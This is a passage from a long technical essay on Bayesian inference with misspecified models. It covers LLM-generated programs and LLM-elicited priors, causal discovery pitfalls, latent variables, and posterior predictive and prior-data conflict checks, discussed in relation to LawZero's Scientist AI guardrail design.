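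So the answer depended on the model having written that program. If a model writes the right program only once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts will miss it 90% of the time. Domke's analysis shows that the method needs a prior broad enough not to give a tiny probability to programs that fit the data very well. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that the weights also assume that one of the sampled programs is adequate, and proposes scoring the blend by stacking instead.

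Equivalent programs can also get different weights. In *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, Jian Xu (2026) wrote a textbook model of exam coaching in eight schools as two equivalent programs. Both give the data exactly the same probability, so they should get equal weight. But that probability is hard to compute, so Large Language Bayes uses an estimate that tends to be too low, by an amount that depends on how the program is written. With a crude estimate, one program got 6.1 times the weight of the other. With the estimate Domke uses, the factor was 1.9 for the eight schools and 8.9 in a problem with 64 groups.

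Jian Xu then had six language models write 360 programs for problems of this kind. GPT-4o mini always used the form that did worse in the eight-schools problem, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A theory's weight could therefore depend on which language model wrote it down. Rewriting each program into verified equivalents and keeping the best estimate nearly closed the gap. This repair doesn't settle whether a theory should gain prior weight because the language model has many ways of expressing it, which Xu treats as a separate disagreement about whether the model's habits make a good prior.

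### A likelihood for a theory in words

Reweighting by likelihood requires each theory to give the data a probability, and a theory written in English often doesn't. Ellis had a language model translate each theory into a Python program that listed the numbers it covered, and assumed that the examples were drawn at random from that list, with a small error rate. There are 7 powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so four examples that fit both theories favour "powers of two" by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1.

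That works less well for "numbers around 20". One translation might cover the 11 numbers from 15 to 25, and another the 5 numbers from 18 to 22. If the examples are 18, 21 and 22, the narrow version gives them about 11 times the probability that the wide one does. If the next example is 16, the narrow version is almost refuted.

The same difficulty arises with risks. "Careless management makes accidents likelier" could be translated into a program that assigns a 1% chance of an accident each year, or one that assigns 10%. The probability of ten years without an accident is 90% under the first program and 35% under the second, so the same record counts much more heavily against the theory under the second translation.

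Researchers have tried other ways around this:

- **Looser rules.** *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) allows rules that hold only with some probability, and found that this brought its model closer to human behaviour.
- **Counting errors.** *Verbalized Particle Posterior* has a language model make predictions from the theory and bases the likelihood on how many are right. Someone still has to decide how much each error counts. If a correct prediction scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, one extra error divides the odds by 9. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, it divides them by 99.
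- **Asking for the likelihood.** Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, use programs where they can. For a shopping assistant that has to judge how well a product fits a customer's answer, they ask a language model directly. The likelihood then has whatever biases the model's judgements have.

A more principled solution is to treat the translation of a theory into a program as uncertain and average over many programs. A vague theory then becomes a probability distribution over precise ones, and the data can shift weight among them. The causal models in the 2026 design are already programs, so each has a likelihood. But a vague theory such as "careless management" still needs a distribution over them, and if a language model supplies it, that choice becomes part of the prior.

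### Asking for numbers

We could also ask a language model how plausible a theory is. Rewording the theory shouldn't change the answer much, because the question is about whether the theory is true. The best tests of this approach ask for quantities whose true values researchers can check, so they don't cover contested political and moral questions.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 such questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but allowing more reasoning did not consistently help. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. If estimates of accident rates were similarly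 too low, a guardrail using them would allow too much.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *LLMs are Overconfident*, where the models' 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time. Both teams fixed most of the overconfidence by using questions with known answers to decide how much to widen the intervals. That method needs known answers, which nobody has for disasters that have never happened.

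These priors can still be useful when combined with data. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for distributions over 178 statistics and found each about as informative as five real observations. For salaries, the prior from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than five observations only 37% of the time. But combining the five observations with that prior gave a better estimate than combining them with a flat prior 71% of the time. For health statistics with 30 observations, the prior made no real difference.

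In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used language models to supply the priors for simple medical prediction models. They asked for the mean and standard deviation of each variable's effect in 100 different wordings and combined the answers. On a private dataset about urinary infections in people with dementia, the resulting model needed over six months less label collection than a model with an uninformative prior to reach the same accuracy.

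The comparison prior in that study was a standard bell curve, but statisticians have stronger default methods. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language-model priors with the best of several such methods on 18 regression problems chosen by fixed rules. With 20 data points, the language model's prior lowered the prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, raised it by 8.8% to 57% on four, and made little difference on the other eight. All 18 used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger one might do better. Two of the four problems where the error rose used artificial data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated.

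Asking the same question in many wordings adds less information than it seems to. Zou and Liu found that errors from repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from different companies had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Suppose each of twenty answers has a typical error of 1, and any two of the errors have a correlation of 0.95. Their average then has a typical error of 0.98, but someone who treated the answers as independent would expect 0.22. Much of the shared error arises because the models report how a variable relates to the outcome on its own, while the regression coefficient measures its effect with the other variables held fixed.

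None of these comparisons used human experts as the benchmark, so they don't show whether language models do better than the people they might replace. The engineers Berger consulted were also badly overconfident at first. Several methods reduce the harm from a bad prior. Zou and Liu's safest was a mixture of the language model's prior and a weak one, with weights determined by the data. On every external problem, its accuracy was at most 7.5% worse than that of the better choice.

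Language models seem to be weaker at supplying the prior than at the arithmetic. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo followed Bayes' rule on one medical dataset but not on another, and that the prior implied by its predictions differed from the one it gave when asked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested newer models on a simple problem with four hypotheses, with the prior and likelihood given in the prompt. Gemma 4 got the exact posterior when it reasoned step by step. Without reasoning, it identified the most probable hypothesis but assigned the wrong probabilities. If the prompt doesn't contain the prior, the model has to supply its own, and correct arithmetic can't make up for a bad one.

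### Data the model has already seen

A prior from a language model can count evidence twice, just as the short phrase "fair coin" could. If the model has learned from a dataset and its beliefs are already proportional to P_0 × likelihood, updating them on the same data gives

P_0 × likelihood²

Counting the data twice gives the generalised posterior with a learning rate of 2, whereas the usual remedy for misspecification is a rate below 1. For the ten coin flips and the uniform prior, it raises the posterior probability that the bias is 0.8 from 63% to 75%. If the model's training text repeated the result so often that the flips counted ten times in all, the probability would reach 99.6%. Popular datasets often appear in hundreds of tutorials, so this much repetition is possible.

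Researchers try to avoid the problem by testing on data the model can't have seen. Domke wrote new problems, and Renda and colleagues used averages for randomly chosen subgroups, such as adults with diabetes in a certain range of mercury levels. Capstick and colleagues used private data and also checked for memorised records. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after their model's training. On these sales, the model's prior beat the best standard method by 5.8% with 20 data points, but the advantage was gone by 100.

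When the variables' names were replaced with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every effect, so whatever it contributed had come from the names. In a separate test with physical formulas that the prompts didn't mention, Gemini got the signs of the effects right but not their sizes.

Knowing from old sales that larger houses cost more is legitimate prior knowledge for predicting new sales, but using it counts the old sales twice if they are also in the dataset. The Scientist AI would have this problem on a huge scale if a language model supplied its prior, because its dataset is meant to include much of the text language models learn from. One could use a language model as the prior and update only on later records. But the model would have learned from the old text without the labels that separate facts from claims, and without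 anything like Bayes' rule.

### Why LawZero starts from scratch

In Remark 3.27, Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model. Their safety guarantees assume that the Predictor learns from labelled records, and from enough of them to learn what factual statements mean. When the records only weakly determine a statement's meaning, they want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer or none. A pretrained model would carry over associations from unlabelled text, where a true claim and a false one may differ only in how often people write them. It might also carry over the human drives that worry Bengio and colleagues.

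A network's starting weights are not its prior, because with unlimited training, an objective whose only minimum is P_n would lead to P_n from any starting point. Real training stops early, so behavior learned in pretraining could remain. The bound on dangerous predictors also assumes that they are rare among freshly initialized networks, and that assumption would need a new argument for networks that have learned to imitate people.

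Bengio and colleagues still think it is worth fine-tuning a pretrained language model with the Scientist AI objective on labelled data, because this could provide evidence on whether the framework improves safety and the accuracy of reasoning. A good result would not establish the guarantee, because the network would not meet one of its conditions. A bad result could be due to behaviour left over from pretraining.

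The design avoids the paraphrase problem for statements, because Q can give two wordings of the same claim a probability of 0.9 each. Bengio and colleagues expect training to give such wordings a shared representation, since one representation explains paraphrases, translations and measurements more compactly than several. Causal models with different code but the same meaning can also be true at once, though the Predictor has to learn which ones are equivalent.

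If LawZero used a language model to measure description lengths, the habits of human writers could enter the prior P_0 even if training started from random weights. A Predictor with zero error would then reproduce those habits.

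## Whether good predictions guarantee true explanations

Even with a sensible prior, a posterior that predicts new records well can be wrong about what causes them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the paths of planets very accurately but whose answers about the forces on them imply a nonsensical force law. That network did not use Bayes' rule, and a prior that favours short programs would probably have led to Newton's law, but a Bayesian posterior can fail in the same way. A guardrail needs to be right about causes because it has to estimate what an action would change.

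### Two directions, one set of records

Suppose two quantities, X and Y, follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. In one causal model, X causes Y, and Y equals 0.5X plus noise with variance 0.75. In another, Y causes X by the same formula with X and Y swapped. Both models imply the same joint distribution, so they give any observational data the same probability. Their predictions differ only for interventions. Setting X to 2 raises the average of Y to 1 if X causes Y, but leaves it at 0 if Y causes X.

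In practice the slope and the variances are unknown, so each direction needs a prior over them. *Parameter Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models* (Geiger and Heckerman, 2002) starts from one prior over the joint distribution and derives from it a matching prior for each direction. The two directions then have equal average likelihoods on every dataset, so someone who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that X causes Y will still have those odds after a billion records.

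Unless our assumptions about the two causal directions are matched so that they predict the same data, the data can seem to reveal the direction when they don't. Suppose we assume that the cause, whether it is X or Y, has variance 1 and that the effect equals the cause plus independent noise with variance 1. The effect then always varies more than the cause. If X really causes Y in this way, each record adds on average 0.5 nats of evidence that X causes Y. But if someone records Y in a unit twice as large, which halves every number, each record adds on average 0.25 nats of evidence for the false claim that Y causes X. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) describes a method that infers direction from differences in variance. The method exploits the tendency of variance to increase from causes to effects in the simulated data that researchers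 commonly use to compare methods.

With more variables, researchers draw causal models as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are diagrams of arrows without loops. Two diagrams are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences among the variables. Suppose rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause accidents. If the effects are linear and the variation is normally distributed, a diagram with both arrows reversed fits the data equally well, and so does one in which wet roads cause both rain and accidents. With equal priors on these three diagrams, the posterior probability that rain causes wet roads is one third. A chain of fifty variables has fifty equivalent versions, one starting from each variable.

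Data can sometimes show the direction of causation. If rain and burst pipes each make roads wet, they are unrelated overall but related among wet roads, and no other causal diagram of these three variables implies this pattern. The distribution of the noise can also help. Let X be 1 or −1 according to a coin toss, and let Y be X plus a second such toss. When Y is 2 or −2, X is certain, but when Y is 0, X could be either value. If Y caused X, the noise in X would therefore depend on Y, so anyone who assumes that noise is unrelated to the cause can conclude that X causes Y.

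*Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (2025) includes a proof that the true causal diagram can be identified from data in linear models where at most one variable has normally distributed noise, even without the common assumption that effects never cancel exactly. But Kugler and colleagues argue that data often cannot test the assumptions behind such results, and that researchers choose among these assumptions largely by convention.

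A hypothesis space of all programs also contains the reverse explanation of the coins, a program that draws Y from its three values, sets X to half of Y when Y is 2 or −2, and otherwise tosses a coin for X. It fits every record exactly as well as the true program, so only the prior can favour one over the other, as with LawZero's two models of mass in kilograms and in pounds. A description-length prior would probably favour the true program, which is simpler.

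### Omitted common causes

On hot days, a factory's canteen sells more cold drinks and its machines break down more often. Measure everything as a difference from the average, and suppose that sales and breakdowns each equal the temperature plus noise, with every variance equal to 1. If nobody recorded the temperature, the best line through the data is

breakdowns = 0.5 × sales

When the canteen sells two cases more than usual, there is on average one more breakdown than usual. This forecast stays accurate as long as people buy drinks for the usual reasons. But a manager who interpreted the slope as a causal effect would expect giving away two extra cases to cause one extra breakdown, when in fact it would cause none. The false model matches the distribution of the recorded quantities exactly, so, as with the solvent, more records of the same kind would never reveal the mistake.

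An omitted cause can also hide a real effect. The following example uses equations from Kugler and colleagues. Suppose riskier plants spend more on safety, so that spending equals a plant's hazard level plus noise, and

accidents = 2 × hazard − spending + noise

Each unit of spending prevents one accident, yet the correlation between spending and accidents is zero if the noise terms have the same variance as the hazard. Without a record of the hazard, spending appears to do nothing, and a guardrail relying on the data could approve a cut. If all the noise is normally distributed, recording the hazard may not be enough to identify the true explanation. A diagram in which spending and accidents both cause the hazard fits the data equally well with one fewer arrow, so it gets a higher score under ordinary Bayesian scoring. If the records included dates, the order of events would rule it out.

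Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, worked out when the posterior adds a false arrow between two variables with a hidden common cause. The arrow improves the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to the number of records, N, while the penalty for an extra parameter grows only with the logarithm of N. The arrow wins if the correlation that remains after allowing for the recorded causes is larger than about

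√(ln N ÷ N)

This threshold is about 0.21 for 100 records, 0.04 for 5,000 and 0.004 for a million. With more data, a weaker hidden cause is enough to produce a false arrow.

They also calculated exact posteriors for simulated systems of five variables, with 5,000 records in each dataset. The results depended on *colliders*, variables with two causes not joined by an arrow. A collider fixes the direction of the arrows into it. The table gives the average posterior probabilities without and with a hidden common cause.

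| Pattern around the affected variables | True arrows | False arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Has colliders, and the false arrow keeps or adds to them | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Has colliders, and the false arrow removes some | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Has no colliders, and the false arrow creates one | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| Has no colliders, and the false arrow creates none | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

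Ghosh and colleagues call the first and third rows "silent failure". The posterior's confidence in the false arrow is about as high as in the true ones, or higher, so a person looking at it has no warning. In the other rows, low confidence in the surrounding arrows gives a reason for doubt.

Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, found similar overconfidence. They simulated four recorded variables, two of which shared an unrecorded cause, so no diagram of those four alone was correct. By 1,000 records, the posterior had put nearly all its weight on one class of equivalent diagrams. In another simulation, the posterior favored the right class when the effects were nearly linear but wrong classes when they were strongly nonlinear.

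### Quantities nobody observes

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and a guardrail might have to infer what a company intends from what it does. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that accurate predictions don't guarantee correct values for such latent variables if the model is wrong. A model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather may attribute the demand for cold drinks to something else that varies with the temperature, so a variable labeled "the consumer's preference" may not measure what the consumer prefers.

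His example is fitting a straight line to a curve. If y is the square of x, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 when x is spread evenly between 2 and 3. More data from either range makes the estimate more precise, but there is no true slope for it to approach. A reader objected that a capable system would also consider curves and quickly find the right one. That is essentially LawZero's answer too, since its hypothesis space includes every program. Another reader said the problem arises when data are plentiful but not rich enough to identify the latent variables, and a larger hypothesis space does not solve that.

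In a related post, Steinhardt and Evans considered systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk. In a simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes she plans rationally assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task, whereas a model that allows for procrastination never does.

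They also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A theory that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Suppose this theory assigns a probability of 99% to each day of work and 1% to the change on the final day. A rival theory is right about the goal but vague about daily routine, and it assigns a probability of 93% to what happens on each of the 100 days. Bayes' rule then favours the false theory by about 5 to 1. After ten such people, the odds are about 16 million to one.

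A theory with both the right goal and an accurate account of the routine would predict better than a theory with only one of them, and a space of all programs contains such a theory. But it may be long, and a network with limited computing power may not find it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to a person's goals, such as what happens on day 100.

### Ten sources that agree

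Much of the Scientist AI's dataset will consist of testimony, so the truth of each claim is a latent variable. Suppose ten websites report that a chemical is safe, each is right 80% of the time, and we start with even odds. If the websites reached their conclusions independently, each report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so ten reports give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If they all copied one source, they provide no more evidence than that source did, and the odds are 4 to 1.

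Economists call the mistake of treating related evidence as independent *correlation neglect*. It appears in *Which misspecifications persist*, alongside overconfidence and omitted variables, as a reason why people's beliefs can exclude the process that actually produces their data. Giving copying even a small prior probability greatly reduces the error:

| Prior probability that all ten copied one source | Odds that the chemical is safe |
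|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 540 to 1 |
| 1% | 57 to 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 4 to 1 |

Past agreement can also reveal copying. Ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question only about 11% of the time. If they have agreed on every question so far, they are almost certainly not independent sources with 80% accuracy. But they could be ten copies of one source that is right 80% of the time, or ten independent experts who are rarely wrong, and both theories predict constant agreement. Checking some of the answers directly would distinguish the two. If a fifth of the shared answers turn out to be wrong, the sources are copying. Where nobody can check the answers, the choice between the theories depends on the prior.

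Testimony alone can't establish which answers are true. If we swap "true" and "false" for every claim, and replace sources that are right 80% of the time with sources that are wrong 80% of the time, every report keeps the same probability. To choose between these two explanations, we assume that people are usually right or check some of the claims ourselves.

### Will facts dominate the explanations?

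Bengio and colleagues expect their system to explain testimony mainly through facts. Their Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior weight will typically include latent facts about the world, and that these facts will be central to explaining the records. They give three reasons to expect this, but say it needs experimental support.

Beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes those causes should give people's reports a higher likelihood. Facts also constrain one another across the whole dataset, whereas accurate records of what people wrote can contain contradictory claims. One fact can also explain reports by many people in different places. Suppose laboratories report whether a compound has a certain property, and each is right 80% of the time. Treating every report as a separate coin toss takes 1 bit per report. A model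 with one latent fact uses 1 bit for the fact and 0.72 bits for each report, so its total is lower after four reports and 277 bits lower after a thousand.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the training procedure requires the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among its possible explanations. The network therefore has to estimate whether claims are true, even in fields with no direct measurements.

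However, a shared belief among chemists could explain the same reports. "Chemists accept that the compound has the property" is also a single variable, and it would save at least as many bits. It might save more, because chemists write what they accept even when it is false. A network could learn to use "the compound has the property" to mean that chemists accept that it does, and the difference would matter only where the accepted opinion was wrong.

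Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden second meaning would lengthen the model's description and fail to fit all the related evidence, including measurements, translations and logical consequences. This is a good answer for chemistry, where measurements sometimes overturn accepted opinion, but it is weaker for intentions, which they class as unobservable. In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of latent variables would drift. He suggested testing whether that meaning matches what an ordinary language model would say.

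The 2026 paper proposes further tests. Developers could read samples of the Explainer's output to see whether facts appear in them, and compare the system's answers about a claim with its answers about who asserted it. They could also check whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations, are logically consistent across related claims, and remain reliable on subjects where the training data contain mostly testimony. These tests should catch a variable whose meaning changes from one question to the next. But a system that always answered with accepted opinion could pass the consistency tests, and it would agree with an ordinary language model most of the time. A sharper test would use claims that experts once accepted and measurements later refuted, with the measurements and everything written after them left out of the training data.

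Requirement 3.16 in the paper doesn't guarantee a true explanation either. It says that, as records accumulate, the dataset must eventually contain as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together. If the observable variables don't distinguish two causal models, the dataset can meet this requirement while the models keep the same relative weights they had in the prior.

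### What experiments can settle

An experiment can settle which of two quantities causes the other, just as a randomised trial would show whether the solvent causes leaks. In the example with X and Y, suppose X causes Y and somebody repeatedly sets X to 2. Each trial adds about 0.52 nats of evidence for the right direction on average, so ten trials give odds of about 180 to 1. In the factory with the canteen, giving away drinks on randomly chosen days would show that they don't cause breakdowns, even if nobody thought of the temperature.

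Interpreting an experiment still requires a model of what the experimenter did. Li and colleagues analysed measurements of 11 proteins in individual cells, considering only diagrams close to one that earlier research supported. Based on 853 cells with no inhibiting drug, diagrams in which the protein Akt affects the protein Erk had a total posterior probability of about 94%. When they added 2,520 cells treated with drugs that inhibit particular proteins, practically all the posterior probability was on one diagram, in which Erk affects Akt.

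The drug data may have corrected the direction, but the reversal alone does not show that they did. The analysis assumed that each drug completely stopped its target's influence and affected nothing else. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic and advise great scepticism about the posterior's certainty. A method that weights diagrams by how well their blend predicts left-out cells gave the same diagram a weight of 91%.

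Even a perfect trial can show that a solvent causes leaks under the trial's conditions without revealing how, and the mechanism may matter at a different temperature. Steinhardt therefore proposed judging a model by how well it predicts across many possible situations, including interventions. He acknowledged that it is unclear how to train for this, because nobody observes most of those situations. He also noted that some people define causation as a correlation that holds across situations. A reader objected that siblings' eye colours are reliably correlated although neither causes the other. Changing one sibling's eye colour would show this, but comparing more families would not.

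The 2026 design trains the Predictor on questions about interventions, and developers could generate some of these questions from sampled causal models. This teaches the Predictor to work out what a causal model implies if somebody acts. The generated questions are not evidence that the causal model is right, because their answers come from that model. For an action nobody has tried, the guardrail has to rely on trials of similar actions, and the causal models determine which actions count as similar.

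## Whether a wrong model can be detected and repaired

A posterior does not show when all of its hypotheses are bad. After 1,000 flips of the coin whose true chance of heads is 0.6, someone who considers only 0.3 and 0.8 will be almost certain of 0.8. But 0.8 predicts about 800 heads, and comparing that with the roughly 600 that turned up reveals that something is wrong. In 1980 George Box recommended making such comparisons part of every analysis, so that people alternate between drawing conclusions from a model and criticising it.

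Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, developed this into a general account of what Bayesian methods are for. They contrast the scientist with an imaginary "Bayesian agent" that only applies Bayes' rule. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while a social scientist usually knows that none of theirs is. In their view, the prior is one more assumption of the model, and people should test it along with the others. Adding "none of the above" to the hypotheses doesn't help much, because someone would have to decide what probability it gives to the data, and that choice would strongly affect every other posterior probability.

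Some Bayesians see no need for tests of this kind. They argue that a person should add any hypothesis they are willing to consider to the space, and that once the space contains them all, there is nothing to reject it in favour of. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every possibility in advance, and that scientists often know a theory has serious problems before they have a replacement, as physicists did with Newton's around 1900. The space of all programs in the Scientist AI design is an attempt to list every possibility.

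Gelman's research on American elections shows why he cares about checking models. His first model of how income affects voting let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs comparing the survey answers with the model's curves showed a poor fit. When he and his colleagues let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in how they vote in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. More survey data could not have revealed this within the first model, because all of its hypotheses gave income the same effect everywhere.

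### Simulating the data again

A common way to test a fitted model is the *posterior predictive check*, which works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities that the posterior gives.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a chosen summary of the simulated data, called the test statistic, T.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the share of simulated datasets in which T is at least as extreme as in the real data.

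This share is the posterior predictive p-value. A small value means that the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data.

Suppose a model allows a coin's chance of heads to be only 0.3 or 0.8, and 100 flips give 60 heads. The posterior favours 0.8 by 6,200 to 1. A posterior predictive check repeatedly draws a hypothesis from this posterior, simulates 100 new flips, and records how often they give 60 heads or fewer. A coin with a 0.8 chance of heads does so only about four times in a million. A coin with a 0.3 chance nearly always does, but the check draws that hypothesis only once in about 6,200 attempts. The p-value is therefore about 0.00016, which is a good reason to look for a third hypothesis.

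The result of a posterior predictive check depends on the choice of test statistic T. Suppose a machine flips a coin 100 times and gets 50 heads followed by 50 tails. Our model assumes independent flips with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and its posterior centres on 0.5. If T is the number of heads, about half of the simulations have at least 50, and the model passes. If T is the number of switches between heads and tails, the simulations average about 49 switches and the real data have one, so the model fails. Few people would think to count switches unless they already suspected that the flips might not be independent.

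Gelman and Shalizi advise checking a model with a statistic that is sensitive to the errors that would invalidate a particular conclusion. With enough data, nearly every model fails some check, so they want to know how it fails and whether the failure matters. Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong, a property that the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity.

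### Data used twice

Posterior predictive checks also tend to be too lenient, because they test the model on data it has already been fitted to. Suppose our prior for some quantity is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and we measure the quantity as 5 with a standard error of 1. The posterior is centred on 2.5. New measurements simulated from it have a standard deviation of 1.22, and about 4% of them are as far from 2.5 as the real one. Before the measurement, the model predicted a value near 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the chance of a value as far out as 5 was about 0.04%, a hundred times smaller.

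A p-value is easy to interpret if it falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time when the model is right, but *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half. In our example they would fall below 0.05 only about 7 times in 10,000, so a cutoff of 0.05 would miss many faults. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) warns that this clustering makes the checks fail to detect misspecification.

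*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) proposes recalibrating the p-value by simulating many datasets from the prior and the likelihood and running the whole check on each. The corrected value is the share of these datasets whose p-value is at least as small as the one from the real data. For our measurement, the correction changes the p-value from 0.04 to 0.0004. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* cites experiments in which corrections of this kind did not solve the problem of using the data twice.

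Another solution is to hold some data back. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes fitting the model to one part of the data and comparing its simulations with the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) states that the p-values from such checks are calibrated under standard conditions. However, the posterior then rests on less data, which can make errors harder to detect.

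| Type of check | Source of the simulations | Compared with | p-value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive (Box) | The prior | The measurement of 5 | 0.0004 |
| Posterior predictive | The posterior after the measurement | The same measurement of 5 | 0.04, too lenient |
| Holdout | The posterior after the measurement | A second measurement, also 5 | 0.04, calibrated |

Developers could test the Scientist AI by holding some records out of its training and comparing the Predictor's probabilities with them. A failure would show that something was wrong, but the cause could be the prior, the treatment of the records, or a network that did not closely approximate P_n.

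*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses the checks as an automatic signal for finding and repairing faulty statistical programs written by language models. Running a program is not enough to test it, because a program based on a bad statistical model can still run and return numbers.

### When the prior and the data disagree

Even without a formal check, we can see that the posterior for our measurement is unsatisfactory. Its 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.9, which excludes both the 0 that the prior favoured and the 5 that we measured. The interval would have been exactly as wide if we had measured 0, so its width does not reflect the disagreement between the prior and the measurement.

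Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two ways a Bayesian model can fail. The data may be surprising under every hypothesis, as 50 heads followed by 50 tails would be if every hypothesis treated the tosses as independent with a fixed bias. Or some hypotheses may fit the data well but have very little prior weight, which is called *prior-data conflict*. Evans and Moshonov check for the first failure before the second, because a conflict with the prior means little if the likelihood is wrong.

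To look for prior-data conflict, they compare the data with what the prior predicted. Box had proposed this comparison for the whole dataset. Evans and Moshonov use only the part of the data that affects the likelihoods, such as the number of heads and not their order. If the prior has centre m and standard deviation s, and each measurement has a standard error of 1, the p-value after n measurements is

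p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|average − m| ÷ √(s² + 1/n)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. With m = 0, s = 1 and one measurement of 5, this is the 0.0004 in the table.

Another example uses a coin, with a Beta(5,20) prior that puts most of its weight on a chance of heads below one half. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads gave nine heads in ten flips, with a p-value of 0.0001. A coin with a 0.25 chance gave one head, with a p-value of 0.74. In the first case, the most probable chance of heads under the posterior is 0.39, far from both the 0.9 observed in the flips and the prior's most probable value of 0.17.

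More data can remove a conflict's effect on the posterior even if the conflict remains. After 100 measurements averaging 5, the posterior in our first example would be centred on 4.95, although the p-value would have fallen below one in a million. For the coin, Evans and Moshonov compare the posterior's most probable value with the one from a uniform prior. By their formula, 440 flips are always enough to bring the two within 0.05 of each other. They consider changing the prior just to remove the conflict hard to justify scientifically.

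A low p-value doesn't show whether the prior is at fault. If the prior summarised a hundred careful measurements, a new reading of 5 would make us suspect the instrument. Two datasets can also conflict, and *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* treats any such conflict as a reason to recheck both the model and the sources.

Like Jeffreys' rule, the p-value depends on the plan of the experiment. If we plan 100 flips, a uniform prior gives every number of heads the same probability, so no result can conflict with it. If we instead flip until the first head and get 99 tails before it, the likelihood is the same as for one head in 100 flips, but the p-value is 0.01. Evans and Moshonov explain that the second plan rules out a coin that never lands heads, while the uniform prior still puts weight on probabilities of heads arbitrarily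 close to zero.

In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) use the KL divergence between posterior and prior to measure how far the data have moved our beliefs. In the example with the measurement of 5, the divergence is 3.2 nats, compared with 0.35 expected under the prior. They also show that, with a great deal of data, Jeffreys' prior cannot conflict with the data by this measure.

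In a space of all programs, prior-data conflict is a more likely fault than a missing hypothesis. The true explanation may be in the space, but its description may be so long that the prior gives it almost no weight. A direct check would require simulating records from P_0, which nobody can do exactly for a space this large.

### Trying other priors

We can also test a conclusion by changing the prior and seeing how much the conclusion changes, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. Jewson describes three versions. In the simplest, the analyst tries whatever alternatives come to mind. A global analysis defines a set of models around the original one and finds the range of conclusions they produce. A local analysis calculates the effect of an extremely small change.

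For the measurement of 5, the posterior centre ranges from 1.0 to 4.5 as the prior's standard deviation increases from 0.5 to 3. A measurement of 0.5 would give centres between 0.10 and 0.45 for the same priors. Nott and colleagues point out that we can expect a conclusion to be robust to the prior only when the prior and data don't conflict.

A standard set of priors for a global analysis keeps most of the original prior and lets the remaining probability be distributed in any way. Moving a tenth of our prior to the value 5 shifts the posterior mean from 2.5 to 4.97, and moving even a thousandth shifts it to about 3.6. The posterior mean is this sensitive because the original prior predicts the measurement so poorly that almost any alternative dominates the posterior.

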